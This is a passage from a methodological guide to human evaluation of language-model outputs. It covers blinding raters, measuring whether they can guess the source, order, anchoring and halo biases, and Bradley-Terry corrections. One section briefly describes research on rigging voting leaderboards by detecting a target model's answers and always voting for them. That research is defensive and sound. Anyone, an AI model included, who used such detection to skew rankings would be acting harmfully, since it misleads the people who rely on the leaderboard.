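Seeing both kinds of label can also tip participants off to a study's purpose, even if every item has a label. Each participant in the eye-tracking study saw human and AI labels, though never both on the same answer. If some of them guessed the purpose and tried to be even-handed, the difference of 0.13 points understates the effect. But Zhu and colleagues' crowdworkers saw both labels side by side and still showed large shifts on all three tasks, so knowing the purpose evidently doesn't make everyone even-handed.

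A team with too few raters for separate blind and labelled groups can have everyone finish the blind ratings before it mentions AI, then rate a new set of texts with the labels shown. The blind ratings are as good as those from a separate test. The labelled ratings are only a rough guide to how readers would receive the texts, because by then the raters have had practice and can probably tell what the team is looking for.

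## Checking whether raters can still guess the source

Hiding every label may not be enough to blind raters, because an answer can reveal which model wrote it. The most obvious case is when a model names itself, which chatbots often do when someone asks who they are. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, discards votes that mention a model's name, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025).

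Other clues are harder to filter. One model may put every answer under headings while another writes in paragraphs. A model may also write 600 words where another writes 200, or repeat the same phrases across answers. If one answer appears in three seconds and the other takes forty, a rater who has used both models may know which is which before reading either.

A rater who recognises a source brings her opinion of it to the vote, so the equation for a single vote must include the label term *l* again. This is worse than an open label in one respect, because the team doesn't know which raters recognised which sources.

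### What software can detect

Software can reliably tell whether an anonymous answer came from a particular model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* trained classifiers on answers from 22 models on Arena's leaderboard. For most models, the classifiers could tell whether an answer came from that model with over 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) gave their detector pairs of answers to Arena prompts, with one answer in each pair from a target model. The detector picked the target's answer in 91% of pairs for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

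Both papers are mainly about how people could cheat by recognising a company's model and voting for it every time. Arena told the 2025 paper's researchers that it knew of no such attempts, and worked with them on defences.

General-purpose models can now do something similar without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models. The three best named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They described GPT's writing as hedged and aphoristic, Claude's as drily witty with quiet endings, and Gemini's as heavy on adjectives and clichés.

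They were much worse at naming the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of them, got only one right out of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. They also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude. A human rater who made the same mistake would judge Moonshot's answer partly by Anthropic's reputation, which could raise or lower the rating.

### What a rater notices

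None of this shows that people can do the same. A classifier can learn from thousands of examples, while a rater reads two answers, often in a hurry, and is supposed to be thinking about something other than their source.

Most studies of people test whether they can tell a human from a machine, and the results vary widely. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in small groups and then judged whether each teammate was human or AI. Their 1,572 judgements were no more accurate than chance. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists had some difficulty telling therapists' answers from models' answers but scored well above chance. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing detected AI text almost perfectly,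 far better than other annotators.

People who are good at guessing the source mostly rely on style. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell human online discussions from generated ones, and analysed the explanations of the 58 participants who were right at least 80% of the time. They mentioned style in 82.5% of their responses. Length came up in 14% of comments, even though the researchers had told the models to write about as many words as the humans had.

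These studies don't test whether raters can tell one model from another, which is a different task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* contains a hint that some can. Since March 2026, Arena has turned some one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Models from the same organisation as the one the visitor had been talking to had an advantage, which Arena now corrects for statistically. Visitors may have recognised a familiar style. But they may also have chosen that organisation's model for the original chat because they like how its models answer, or its models may be better at continuing a conversation that another of its models began.

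How well raters can guess the source depends so much on the texts and the raters that a team has to test its own raters instead of relying on a figure from another study.

### Asking for a guess

The usual check comes from clinical trials, where researchers ask patients whether they think they got the treatment or the placebo. Once raters have finished rating, an evaluation team can tell them that a doctor wrote one letter in each pair and a model wrote the other. The team then shows each rater a pair she has already judged and asks which letter the model wrote and how sure she is. She can also answer "don't know".

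Raters should be asked to guess the source only at the end, because those who know they will have to guess start looking for clues. To measure confidence in the guess, *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, an analysis of a back-pain trial, used a scale from 0 (strongly certain of having had the placebo) to 100 (strongly certain of having had the real treatment), with 50 meaning uncertain.

Trials often summarise the guesses with the Bang blinding index:

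index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number. If 200 raters are each asked once, and 120 are right, 40 are wrong and 40 are unsure, the index is (120 − 40)/200 = 0.40.

This number can be read as the share of raters who knew the source, excluding lucky guessers. If 80 of the 200 raters knew, 80 guessed at random and 40 declined to guess, about 40 of the guessers would be right and 40 wrong. That gives 120 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the 80 raters who knew are 40% of the total.

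Unsure raters count in the denominator of the index but not in the numerator. An older index treats "don't know" as strong evidence that blinding worked. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that Bang and colleagues gave this answer less weight because some people may choose it to seem balanced rather than because they have no idea. If the 40 unsure raters in the example had been forced to choose and had split like the others, 150 raters in total would have been right and 50 wrong, giving an index of 0.50. A team should therefore report how many raters were right, wrong and unsure.

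Trial researchers use rules of thumb to decide when the index is too high. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* classes a group as unblinded at 0.2 or above, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* accepts values up to 0.30. These cut-offs are only conventions, and they are of little use in small samples. In the trial in *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, 6 of the 11 treated patients guessed correctly, 3 guessed wrongly and 2 were unsure, which gives an index of 0.27 with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.78. With 200 raters, the 0.40 in the example has a margin of error of about 0.11.

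The same trial shows why each group needs its own index. Of the 11 patients who had the control treatment, 1 guessed correctly and 6 thought they had received the real treatment, which gives an index of −0.45. Combining the two groups would give −0.09, which looks like random guessing, although patients in both groups tended to believe they had received the real treatment.

Something similar can happen when raters judge letters one at a time. If they call 80% of the doctors' letters and 80% of the model's letters human, the index is 0.6 for the doctors' letters and −0.6 for the model's. The raters can't tell the letters apart, but they usually assume that a human wrote them.

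An index of zero means chance only when raters choose between two models. If they must choose among five, random guessing is right 20% of the time and the index is −0.6, so it is simpler to ask about two.

### Why a right guess may not mean a leak

The main difficulty is that raters may base their guesses on how much they liked the answer. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which blog readers judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named a favourite. The 9,152 people in the main analysis judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and each picture's general appearance.

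Liking a picture made people more inclined to say a human had made it, and the effect was about the same size whether the favourite was made by a human or an AI. People were therefore more accurate than usual about human-made favourites and less accurate about AI-made ones, but not noticeably better at telling the two apart.

Suppose raters have no idea who wrote each discharge letter, so they assume the doctor wrote whichever one they prefer. If they prefer the doctor's letter in 70% of pairs, 70% of their guesses will be right and the index will be 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. This is the same figure as before, although nothing has revealed the source to them. If they prefer the model's letter in 70% of pairs, the index will be −0.40.

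Real guesses show some signs of this. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, five by famous poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5, and guessed the author of each right after rating it. They rated ChatGPT's poems higher and called them human more often than the poets' poems (61% against 55%), so slightly fewer than half of all guesses were right. For each extra point a person gave a poem on a 7-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human.

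The results don't show whether people credited a picture to a human because they loved it or loved it because they thought a human had made it. In the picture test, participants named their favourite after making all their guesses. In the poem experiment, participants rated the poems before guessing, but a hunch about the author, formed while reading, could still have affected the ratings.

If raters guess the source from how much they like a letter, the ratings are sound and only the index is misleading. If they instead like a letter more or less because of who they think wrote it, the ratings contain a source-identity effect even though nobody saw a label. Guesses unrelated to the true source then mostly add noise, because they help the doctor's letters about as often as the model's, but guesses that are usually right give one side an advantage.

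Raters' confidence is a limited guide to whether they have guessed the source correctly. For six of the pictures, people also said how sure they were. Those who judged their favourite to be human-made were more confident than others who judged the same picture. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of AI-generated faces in which the people who made the most errors were the most confident.

Correct guesses can also be harmless. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to compare AI answers with human ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They judged the AI answer less human in 93.3% of 134 comparisons. If those judgements were guesses about the source, the index would be 0.87. Yet people preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons, so recognising AI writing evidently didn't stop them from preferring it.

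The two questions appeared together, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one may have primed the answer to the other. Someone who has just called an answer machine-like may try harder to be fair to it. The study also has no group of raters who failed to recognise the AI answers, so the preference might have been higher or lower if raters had not recognised them.

These results seem to conflict with the picture test, in which people attributed the pictures they liked to humans. A likely reason is that the organiser of that test had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, so people had little besides their own reaction to judge by. The AI answers were easy to spot, so people's liking for an answer had less chance to affect their guess.

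To find out whether its index reflects recognition or preference, a team can ask raters what gave the source away. An answer like "it had the same bullet points as ChatGPT" suggests a leak, while "it was kinder" suggests a preference. The team can also calculate the index for only the pairs that raters called a tie. Preference can't easily explain guesses about those pairs, so an index that stays near 0.40 suggests that raters recognized the source.

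Guessing the source probably biases ratings less than an open label does. In Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, true labels lowered the AI passages' share by 7.5 points. If 40% of raters recognise the source and react as they would to a label, the share falls by about 0.4 × 7.5 = 3 points. By this rough estimate, a 2-point lead might not survive, but a 15-point lead would.

### Removing the clues

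Removing names is easy and barely affects quality. The team searches for model and company names, phrases such as "as an AI", and signatures and letterheads on the human texts. It can blank these out or drop the whole item, as Arena does with votes. Dropping the item is safer when a gap in the text would itself hint at the source. The team can hide differences in response speed just as easily by generating the answers in advance or holding back the faster one until both are ready.

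Uniform formatting goes further by giving every text the same font, quotation marks and treatment of headings and lists. This helps, but *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that formatting contributed only moderately to what made models recognisable. Its classifier did almost as well after the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, which suggests that much of what identifies a model is its word choice. People can't read shuffled text, so the clues that remain may matter less to them than to a classifier.

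The most thorough remedy is to rewrite everything in one style. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared ideas from 49 human researchers with ideas from a model. Both the researchers and the model worked on the same topics and filled in the same template, with sections such as the problem, the proposed method and a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, expert judges correctly identified whether an idea came from AI or a human 50% of the time, which gives a blinding index of zero if they all made a choice. In the main study, 79 experts reviewed the ideas blind and judged the AI ideas to be more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible.

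Rewriting can change a proposal's substance as well as its style, so Si checked every human proposal by hand to make sure nothing was lost. This was sensible, but an outsider would have been more independent. The 50% result is also uncertain, because a small test can miss a moderate ability to tell human proposals from model-written ones.

Even a perfect rewrite leaves the ideas unchanged, and they may still reveal the source. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who had come up with a text's ideas, separately from who had worded it. When AI had worded the text, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified human ideas about 99% of the time and a model's ideas about 89% of the time. AI had only lightly polished some of the human texts, so the source of the ideas might be harder to identify after a full rewrite. Human reviewers may miss signs that Fable 5.2 detects, but an expert who has read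 many AI proposals could learn some of them.

Rewriting changes the style, which may be part of what the raters should judge. This matters fairly little for research ideas, because dull prose doesn't make a good idea worse, though Si and colleagues note that researchers may signal quality through the way they write. *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a 2025 follow-up, relied less on the write-up. Researchers carried out the ideas, and reviewers used a new form to judge whether the method worked better than established ones.

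Rewriting answers to hide their source may also change how good they are. Most of the value of a condolence letter is in its wording, so if a model rewrites a doctor's letter and a rival model's letter in the same even tone, raters can no longer reward the better wording. Rewriting may also improve a text. When Zhang and colleagues had a model revise the AI answers to explain less, the share that looked more human than the real answer rose from 6.7% to 31.1%, and the share that people preferred rose from 60.4% to 67.4%, though the rise in preference could be due to chance.

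A model from outside the comparison is a better choice of rewriter, because a competing model would probably change its own answers least. Style matters more in a discharge letter than in a research idea, but less than in a letter of condolence. The hospital could have one group of raters check the facts and completeness of rewritten letters, and a separate group judge the clarity and tone of the originals, with only names and layout made uniform. It would then need the guessing check mainly for the second group, whose letters keep their original style.

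## Arranging the answers and the time to read them

Even when raters don't know where two answers came from, they have to read one first, often in a hurry. The order of the answers, a score on the screen or a confident opening sentence can sway them before they finish reading. These influences arise during the rating, unlike a description that raters read beforehand, so the team can reduce them by changing the screen, the questions and the time allowed.

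### Which answer comes first

Suppose model A wins 58% of votes when raters see its answer first and 50% when they see it second. A team that always puts A first will report a win rate of 58%. A team that counterbalances, showing each pair equally often in both orders, will report 54%. In the equation for one vote, 58% is a log-odds of 0.32 and 50% is zero, so half of A's lead in the fixed-order test (0.16) is real and the other half comes from being shown first.

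The largest recent measurement in people comes from debates, where one side argues before the other. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time, whichever side was right. In the 72 cases where the researchers had not also tried to exploit a bias, accuracy was 75% when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

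A rater comparing two short answers can look back and forth between them, and the effects seem much smaller in such comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. With some 9,000 tasks, this 5.1-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If order caused all of it, the order term would be about 0.13, nearly as large as in the invented example. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

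*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. In its analysis of 27,734 entries with the sides randomised, people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. This result is good evidence only if the order was random when people voted, because shuffling the answers afterwards would produce it even if raters had a strong order bias.

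Another approach is to show the same pair again with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of ten Indian languages, did this with a tenth of its pairs, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. The direction of the changes matters more than their number, however. In the invented example, if only order changed verdicts, 92% of them would stay the same after the swap, yet A would still gain eight points from coming first. *PARIKSHA* also found no overall lean towards either side, which suggests that the changes mostly cancelled out.

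Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had each crowdworker judge 15 pairs of answers in both orders. They counted a pair as showing order bias if the worker chose the first answer both times, or the second answer both times, and reported whichever pattern was more common. That pattern appeared in 20% of pairs, compared with about 25% for random clicking. Random clicking is a lenient standard, though, because a rater who cared only about quality would score zero. It is also unclear how much of the 20% reflects a preference for one position, since workers who chose the other position both times just as often would merely have been inconsistent.

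The human results in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) are harder to use. The introduction describes crowdworkers as almost unbiased about order, but the analysis reports a notable preference for the first answer. Experts leaned towards the second answer, but they judged only 200 comparisons.

Because the direction of the order effect differs across these results, a team can't use a correction from another study. Counterbalancing removes the effect from a model's average whether it favors the first or second answer, and takes almost no extra work. Putting each pair in a random order is nearly as good. If chance put A first in 60% of comparisons, A's win rate in the example would be 54.8% instead of 54%.

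A fixed order can also make it impossible to tell afterwards whether order affected the answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the interface always listed the correct option first on one set of difficult science questions. Participants chose it 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the first option on other tests, where the order was random. The paper treats the higher figure as a sign of position bias, but participants may sometimes have chosen the first option because they knew it was correct.

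### Scores and majorities on the screen

Seeing a number can influence people's later judgements even if the number has little to do with what they are judging. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people start from the number and adjust too little. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested it with 77 crowdworkers, who scored replies from three simple chatbots for readability and coherence on a scale with no fixed maximum. About half of the workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100.

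The reference raised the average score by about 14 points (from 58.92 to 72.94) when workers rated both qualities on one screen, and by about 8 points (from 61.25 to 69.02) when each quality had its own screen. Separate screens may weaken anchoring, but each group had only 18 to 22 people, so the difference between the two increases could well be due to chance.

Some of the increase may not be bias. On a scale with no maximum, a score of 60 means little unless workers know what kind of text scores 100, and the reference may have helped them use the scale as intended. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number from that of the reference text.

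Workers who saw the reference usually agreed with one another more. When they rated coherence on a separate screen, the reference raised agreement from 0.15 to 0.73, on a measure where 1 is perfect. They may have agreed more just because they started from the same number, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate. Without a reference, agreement on coherence was much lower on a separate screen (0.15) than when workers rated both qualities together (0.76).

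A false claim about what most people prefer can also sway raters. Koo and colleagues told workers that 85% of people preferred one of two answers, then showed the pair again with the claim attached to the other answer. Workers followed the claim both times in 47% of pairs. A rater who ignored the claim would never do this, and random clicking would produce 25%. An irrelevant remark, such as that one system liked oranges and apples, had a weaker effect, at 35%. Some of the 47% may therefore come from inconsistency, or from attention drawn to whichever system the sentence named, rather than trust in the majority.

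Raters should not see earlier scores, vote counts or a model judge's verdict before they give their own ratings. A form that opens with "4" already selected has the same problem as a displayed score, so the fields should start blank.

Early impressions don't always last, at least when people can check each item. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how they handled the next seven. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work.

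### Confident, long and fluent answers

The halo effect, in which an overall impression affects scores for separate qualities, can distort fact-checking as well as ratings of trust and rapport. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of this by occasionally showing raters an answer to the wrong prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided the answer was bad and then assumed it contained mistakes.

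The halo effect can also make evaluators miss mistakes. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed models to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
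|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones. The researchers' figures seem to be based on only about 60 answers per style, so the rise in their error rate from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between the two groups is too wide to be explained by sample size alone. Hosking and colleagues also tested complicated vocabulary, which made little difference to the errors crowdworkers reported.

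The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore probably spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error, which is too little time for most people to look up every claim.

Wu and Aji compared the effects of false statements, brevity and bad grammar. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, some correct and others with deliberate flaws, and edited the results by hand. One answer with major errors recommended relieving stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

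On the chess-style scale, crowdworkers rated answers of about 100 words with several major errors at 1025 and correct answers of about 50 words at 970. At that 55-point gap, the answer with errors should win about 58% of votes. Experts reversed the order, rating the answers with errors at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029, so the correct answer should win about 69% of their votes.

The result for grammar is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Crowdworkers rated correct but ungrammatical answers at 1015, 10 points below the answers with major errors, which is practically a tie. Answers with one minor factual error beat the ungrammatical ones more clearly, at 1074. That preference may be reasonable, since an invented name in advice about stress can matter less to a reader than a paragraph of broken English.

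A preference for longer answers is similarly hard to classify as a bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information. People chose the longer answer 52% of the time in Koo and colleagues' experiment. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, raters favoured longer answers especially often in Hindi, but the benchmark does not separate length from content. In *PARIKSHA*, the preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. To isolate the effect of length, a team could pad an answer without adding information and see whether its win rate rises.

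### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which could keep style from hiding errors. It did little for the crowdworkers, whose accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. Experts rated the same two sets 1040 and 787 for accuracy.

With a separate question, raters know what to look for, but they still need the knowledge or means to find it. Watts and colleagues' raters had to search online to check for invented facts, and said this made scoring single answers slower than comparing pairs. A team can make the work easier by supplying sources. For example, someone checking a discharge letter needs the patient's notes, because a web search won't show that the dose is wrong.

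The order of the questions can also affect the overall scores. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just worked through a list of errors gave overall scores more closely tied to those errors than people who had never seen the list. To learn what users would prefer, the team should ask raters for their overall verdict before showing them any checklist, or get it from a separate group. If the team wants accuracy to count for more, it may make sense to put the checklist first, but the order should then be the same for every model.

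When the answers differ greatly in polish, it is safest to have separate groups of raters judge clarity and accuracy, as with the rewritten discharge letters. A rater who has just given an answer full marks for clarity may be reluctant to call it false.

Majority votes are a poor way to combine fact-checks. If each of four raters has a 25% chance of spotting an error, at least three will spot it only about 5% of the time, but at least one will spot it 68% of the time. It is better to have each rater quote the false sentence and give a source, then have an expert check every reported error and accept those that are well supported, even if the other three raters noticed nothing.

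### Whether more time helps

Raters with more time probably rely less on first impressions, but the evidence from these experiments is indirect. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before they could submit a verdict. Reading two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds at an ordinary pace, so the delay could stop instant clicking but not skimming. Their experts spent about two minutes on each comparison and noticed more errors than the crowdworkers, but they were also more highly educated, so the extra time may not have been the reason.

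Santhanam and colleagues' data even suggest the opposite. When both questions were on one screen, workers who took longer than average gave mean scores of 39.65 without the reference and 72.35 with it. Faster workers' mean scores were almost equal, at 71.19 and 73.53. Slower workers may have paid closer attention to the reference or been less sure of their own judgement. The workers set their own pace, and some may have taken a break, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a team gave everyone more time.

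Santhanam and colleagues suggest giving some raters a strict deadline to compare intuitive and careful judgements. An evaluation team could do this on a small scale by randomly assigning raters either one minute or five minutes per pair. If model A wins 60% of the quick comparisons and 52% of the slow ones, part of its advantage depends on raters reading hastily.

The team should measure how long a few careful raters take to judge a pair of answers when they check every important claim, and use that time to set the workload for the main evaluation. Paying raters by the hour is safer than paying them per pair, because a per-pair fee rewards those who skip the checking.

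### Rating an answer again after using it

Even a careful reader can't always tell whether advice will work. The clearest evidence comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the follow-up study in which 43 researchers carried out ideas from human experts and a language model. Each researcher received one random idea from their chosen topic, and the work took 103 hours on average. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects.

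On a 10-point scale, the average overall score of the model's ideas fell from 5.38 before the work to 3.41 afterwards, a drop of 1.98. The human ideas fell by only 0.63, from 4.60 to 3.97. The gap was wider for effectiveness, where the model's ideas lost 1.88 points and the human ideas almost nothing. Reviewers evidently overestimated the model's ideas when they read the proposals.

The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 19 human ideas and 24 from the model, that lead was not statistically significant, though the difference between the two drops was. The model's ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of their drop is weak evidence about current models. Different reviewers scored the finished projects, and they could see experimental results, so the study shows the value of seeing an idea tested more than the value of thinking about it for longer.

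Few evaluators can spend 103 hours on each answer, but many answers can be tested with less work. A programmer can run the code, and a tenant can report whether the landlord fixed the boiler. A hospital could randomly give patients either a doctor's letter or a model's letter, ask them how clear it was, and call a week later to find out whether they took the right tablets. Suppose the model's letters score 4.4 out of 5 for clarity and the doctors' letters 4.1, but only 70% of patients with the model's letters take their tablets correctly, compared with 78% of patients with the doctors' letters. The hospital should then give more weight to the tablet results than to the clarity scores. It would need about 470 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that 8-point difference.

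Later ratings also have problems. A user may blame a good letter that failed because the landlord was stubborn. Random assignment spreads such bad luck evenly between the models on average. Disappointed users may also be less likely to reply, so the team should report how many people answered for each model. A letter of condolence may have no later outcome worth measuring, and the reader's first reaction is much of what matters.

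### Setting up the rating session

For an evaluation of 1,000 pairs, the team can show each model's answers equally often on each side, then repeat 100 pairs with the sides swapped and another 100 in their original order to measure ordinary inconsistency. The repeats should come in a later session, because raters who recognise a pair may try to be consistent. If 20% of verdicts change in the original order and 28% with the sides swapped, order probably accounts for some of the extra 8 points, though with 100 pairs of each kind a gap that small could be due to chance.

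The team can also compare win rates in the two orders across the whole evaluation, which uses far more votes. This comparison still needs about 600 votes in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 58% and 50% in the invented example. A team with fewer votes should counterbalance anyway, since it could miss a real order effect.

Raters who judge an answer again after using it should not see their first score, because their own scores can anchor them too.

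## Measuring and correcting the bias that remains

Blinding and counterbalancing keep many influences out of the votes, but some remain, and a team deliberately introduces others when it runs a labelled test alongside a blind one. Each influence has its own term in the equation for a single vote. A team can estimate these terms and subtract them from its results only if it recorded the relevant factors and varied them across votes.

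### From wins to strengths

The Bradley-Terry model keeps only the quality term from the equation for one vote. It gives each language model a single number, its strength, and the log-odds that A beats B are A's strength minus B's. Suppose raters compare three language models 100 times per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 75 times. The first two results put each model 0.41 above the next, which implies that A should beat C 69% of the time rather than the observed 75%. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the software finds the set that makes the actual votes most probable. Here that set puts neighbouring models 0.49 apart, which predicts win rates of 62%, 62% and 73%.

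The calculation is an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row with a 1 in one model's column, a −1 in the other model's column and zeros elsewhere, and the regression fits one coefficient per column. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the Arena leaderboard, does this in a few lines of code.

The fit fails if no chain of comparisons links two sets of models, because the votes then can't determine their relative strengths. It also fails if a model wins all its votes, since its best-fitting strength is then infinite. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted strengths to random samples of human votes on 20 models from Arena. Of the sample sizes they tried, 800 votes was the smallest at which every sample gave finite strengths.

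### Adding order, labels and groups

Each further influence adds a column. The order column is 1 if A came first and −1 if B did. The label column is 1 if A was labeled human and B was labeled AI, −1 if the labels were reversed, and 0 if there were no labels.

A single column for "older rater" can't show which model older people prefer, because a rater's age is the same whichever answer she is reading. The fit needs more columns, with a separate adjustment for each model in each group. In the earlier invented example, A won 60% of younger raters' votes and 45% of older raters', which is 0.41 and −0.20 in log-odds. The midpoint is 0.10, and the group adjustment raises it by 0.30 for younger raters and lowers it by 0.30 for older raters. Census weights then determine how much each group counts.

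Suppose a research team asks raters to compare a model's letters with doctors' letters, shown in both orders. Half the raters see true labels and the rest see reversed labels. The table gives the model's share of votes, with log-odds in brackets.

| Model's letter | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | 52.0% (0.08) | 65.5% (0.64) |
| Shown second | 44.0% (−0.24) | 57.9% (0.32) |

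The model scores 0.32 lower in both columns when it comes second instead of first, so the order term is half of that, 0.16. Reversing the labels adds 0.56 in both rows, so the label term is 0.28. The average of all four cells, 0.20, is the model's lead in quality. With no labels and no order effect, that lead corresponds to 55% of votes.

With four results and only three unknowns, the team can make one check, which is whether the effects of order and labels are additive. If coming second lowered the result by 0.32 under true labels but by 0.60 under reversed ones, they would not be, and the team would need another term for their interaction.

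### The label term in a real experiment

Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, which had blind, true-label and reversed-label groups, provides real figures. Let *q* be the AI passages' lead in quality, and *l* the advantage of carrying the human label when the rival carries the AI label. True labels put that advantage on the human passage and reversed labels put it on the AI passage:

true labels: *q* − *l* = ln(0.478/0.522) = −0.088

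reversed labels: *q* + *l* = ln(0.615/0.385) = 0.468

Half the difference between the two results is *l* = 0.278, and their mean is *q* = 0.190. The published odds ratio is 1.75, and its interval of 1.46 to 2.11 corresponds to values of *l* between about 0.19 and 0.37. On the Elo scale, 0.278 is a bonus of about 48 points.

A lead of 0.190 implies that people would choose the AI passages 54.7% of the time without labels. The blind group, whose votes were not used in the calculation, chose them 55.3% of the time. This close match supports treating the label as a bonus added to the quality of the text. A team can therefore estimate the label term without deceiving anyone, by comparing a blind group with a true-label group. With these data, that method gives 0.301 instead of 0.278.

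But the test is not very sensitive. The blind share alone has a margin of error of 3.2 points. Even if the human label helped the AI passages twice as much as the AI label hurt them, an experiment of this size would probably not detect the difference. The agreement is also weak evidence for using log-odds, because a plain average of the two percentages gives the same 54.7%.

The sum fits the crowdworkers' news summaries less well. From their two labelled results, it predicts 59.2% without labels, against an observed 55.0%.

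Even a perfect match wouldn't show how much of the 0.278 comes from each label, since the two labels always appeared together. The 54.7% is only an estimate of what people choose without labels. If people also favour smooth prose, *q* includes that preference.

### What the design has to vary

Suppose a team always shows its new model first and the old one second, and the new model wins 58% of votes, a log-odds of 0.32. The new model might be better by 0.32, with no order effect. The models might be equal, with an order effect of 0.32. Or the new model might be worse by 0.10, with an order effect of 0.42. All three explanations predict 58%, so a million more votes would make the estimated win rate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between them. The regression can't separate the two effects either, because the order column is identical to the new model's column.

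Showing a single pair in both orders is enough to separate the two, as Cai and colleagues prove. They also show that a team can sometimes recover the order effect when no pair appears in both orders, provided that the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose A wins 60% when shown before B, B wins 60% when shown before C, and C wins 45% when shown before A. Adding the three log-odds cancels every strength, because each model appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is three times the order effect:

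0.405 + 0.405 − 0.201 = 0.609, so *d* = 0.20

This correction assumes that presentation order has the same effect on every pair and that preferences aren't circular. It is useful for old data, but a team planning a new evaluation should counterbalance the order instead. A team can't use a loop if it only compares its new model with older ones, because the older models are never compared with each other.

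Adding an order term can improve the analysis even when votes are counterbalanced. When the order effect is strong, many votes go to whichever answer came first, and the models look closer than they are. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of model judges, derives that for nearly equal answers, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *D*², where *D* is the first answer's win rate minus the second's when both are equally good. If votes between equal answers split 54 to 46, *D* is 0.08 and the gap shrinks by less than 1%. If they split 80 to 20, *D* is 0.6, and a true gap of 0.50 looks like 0.32. Including the order term in the fit restores the true gap.

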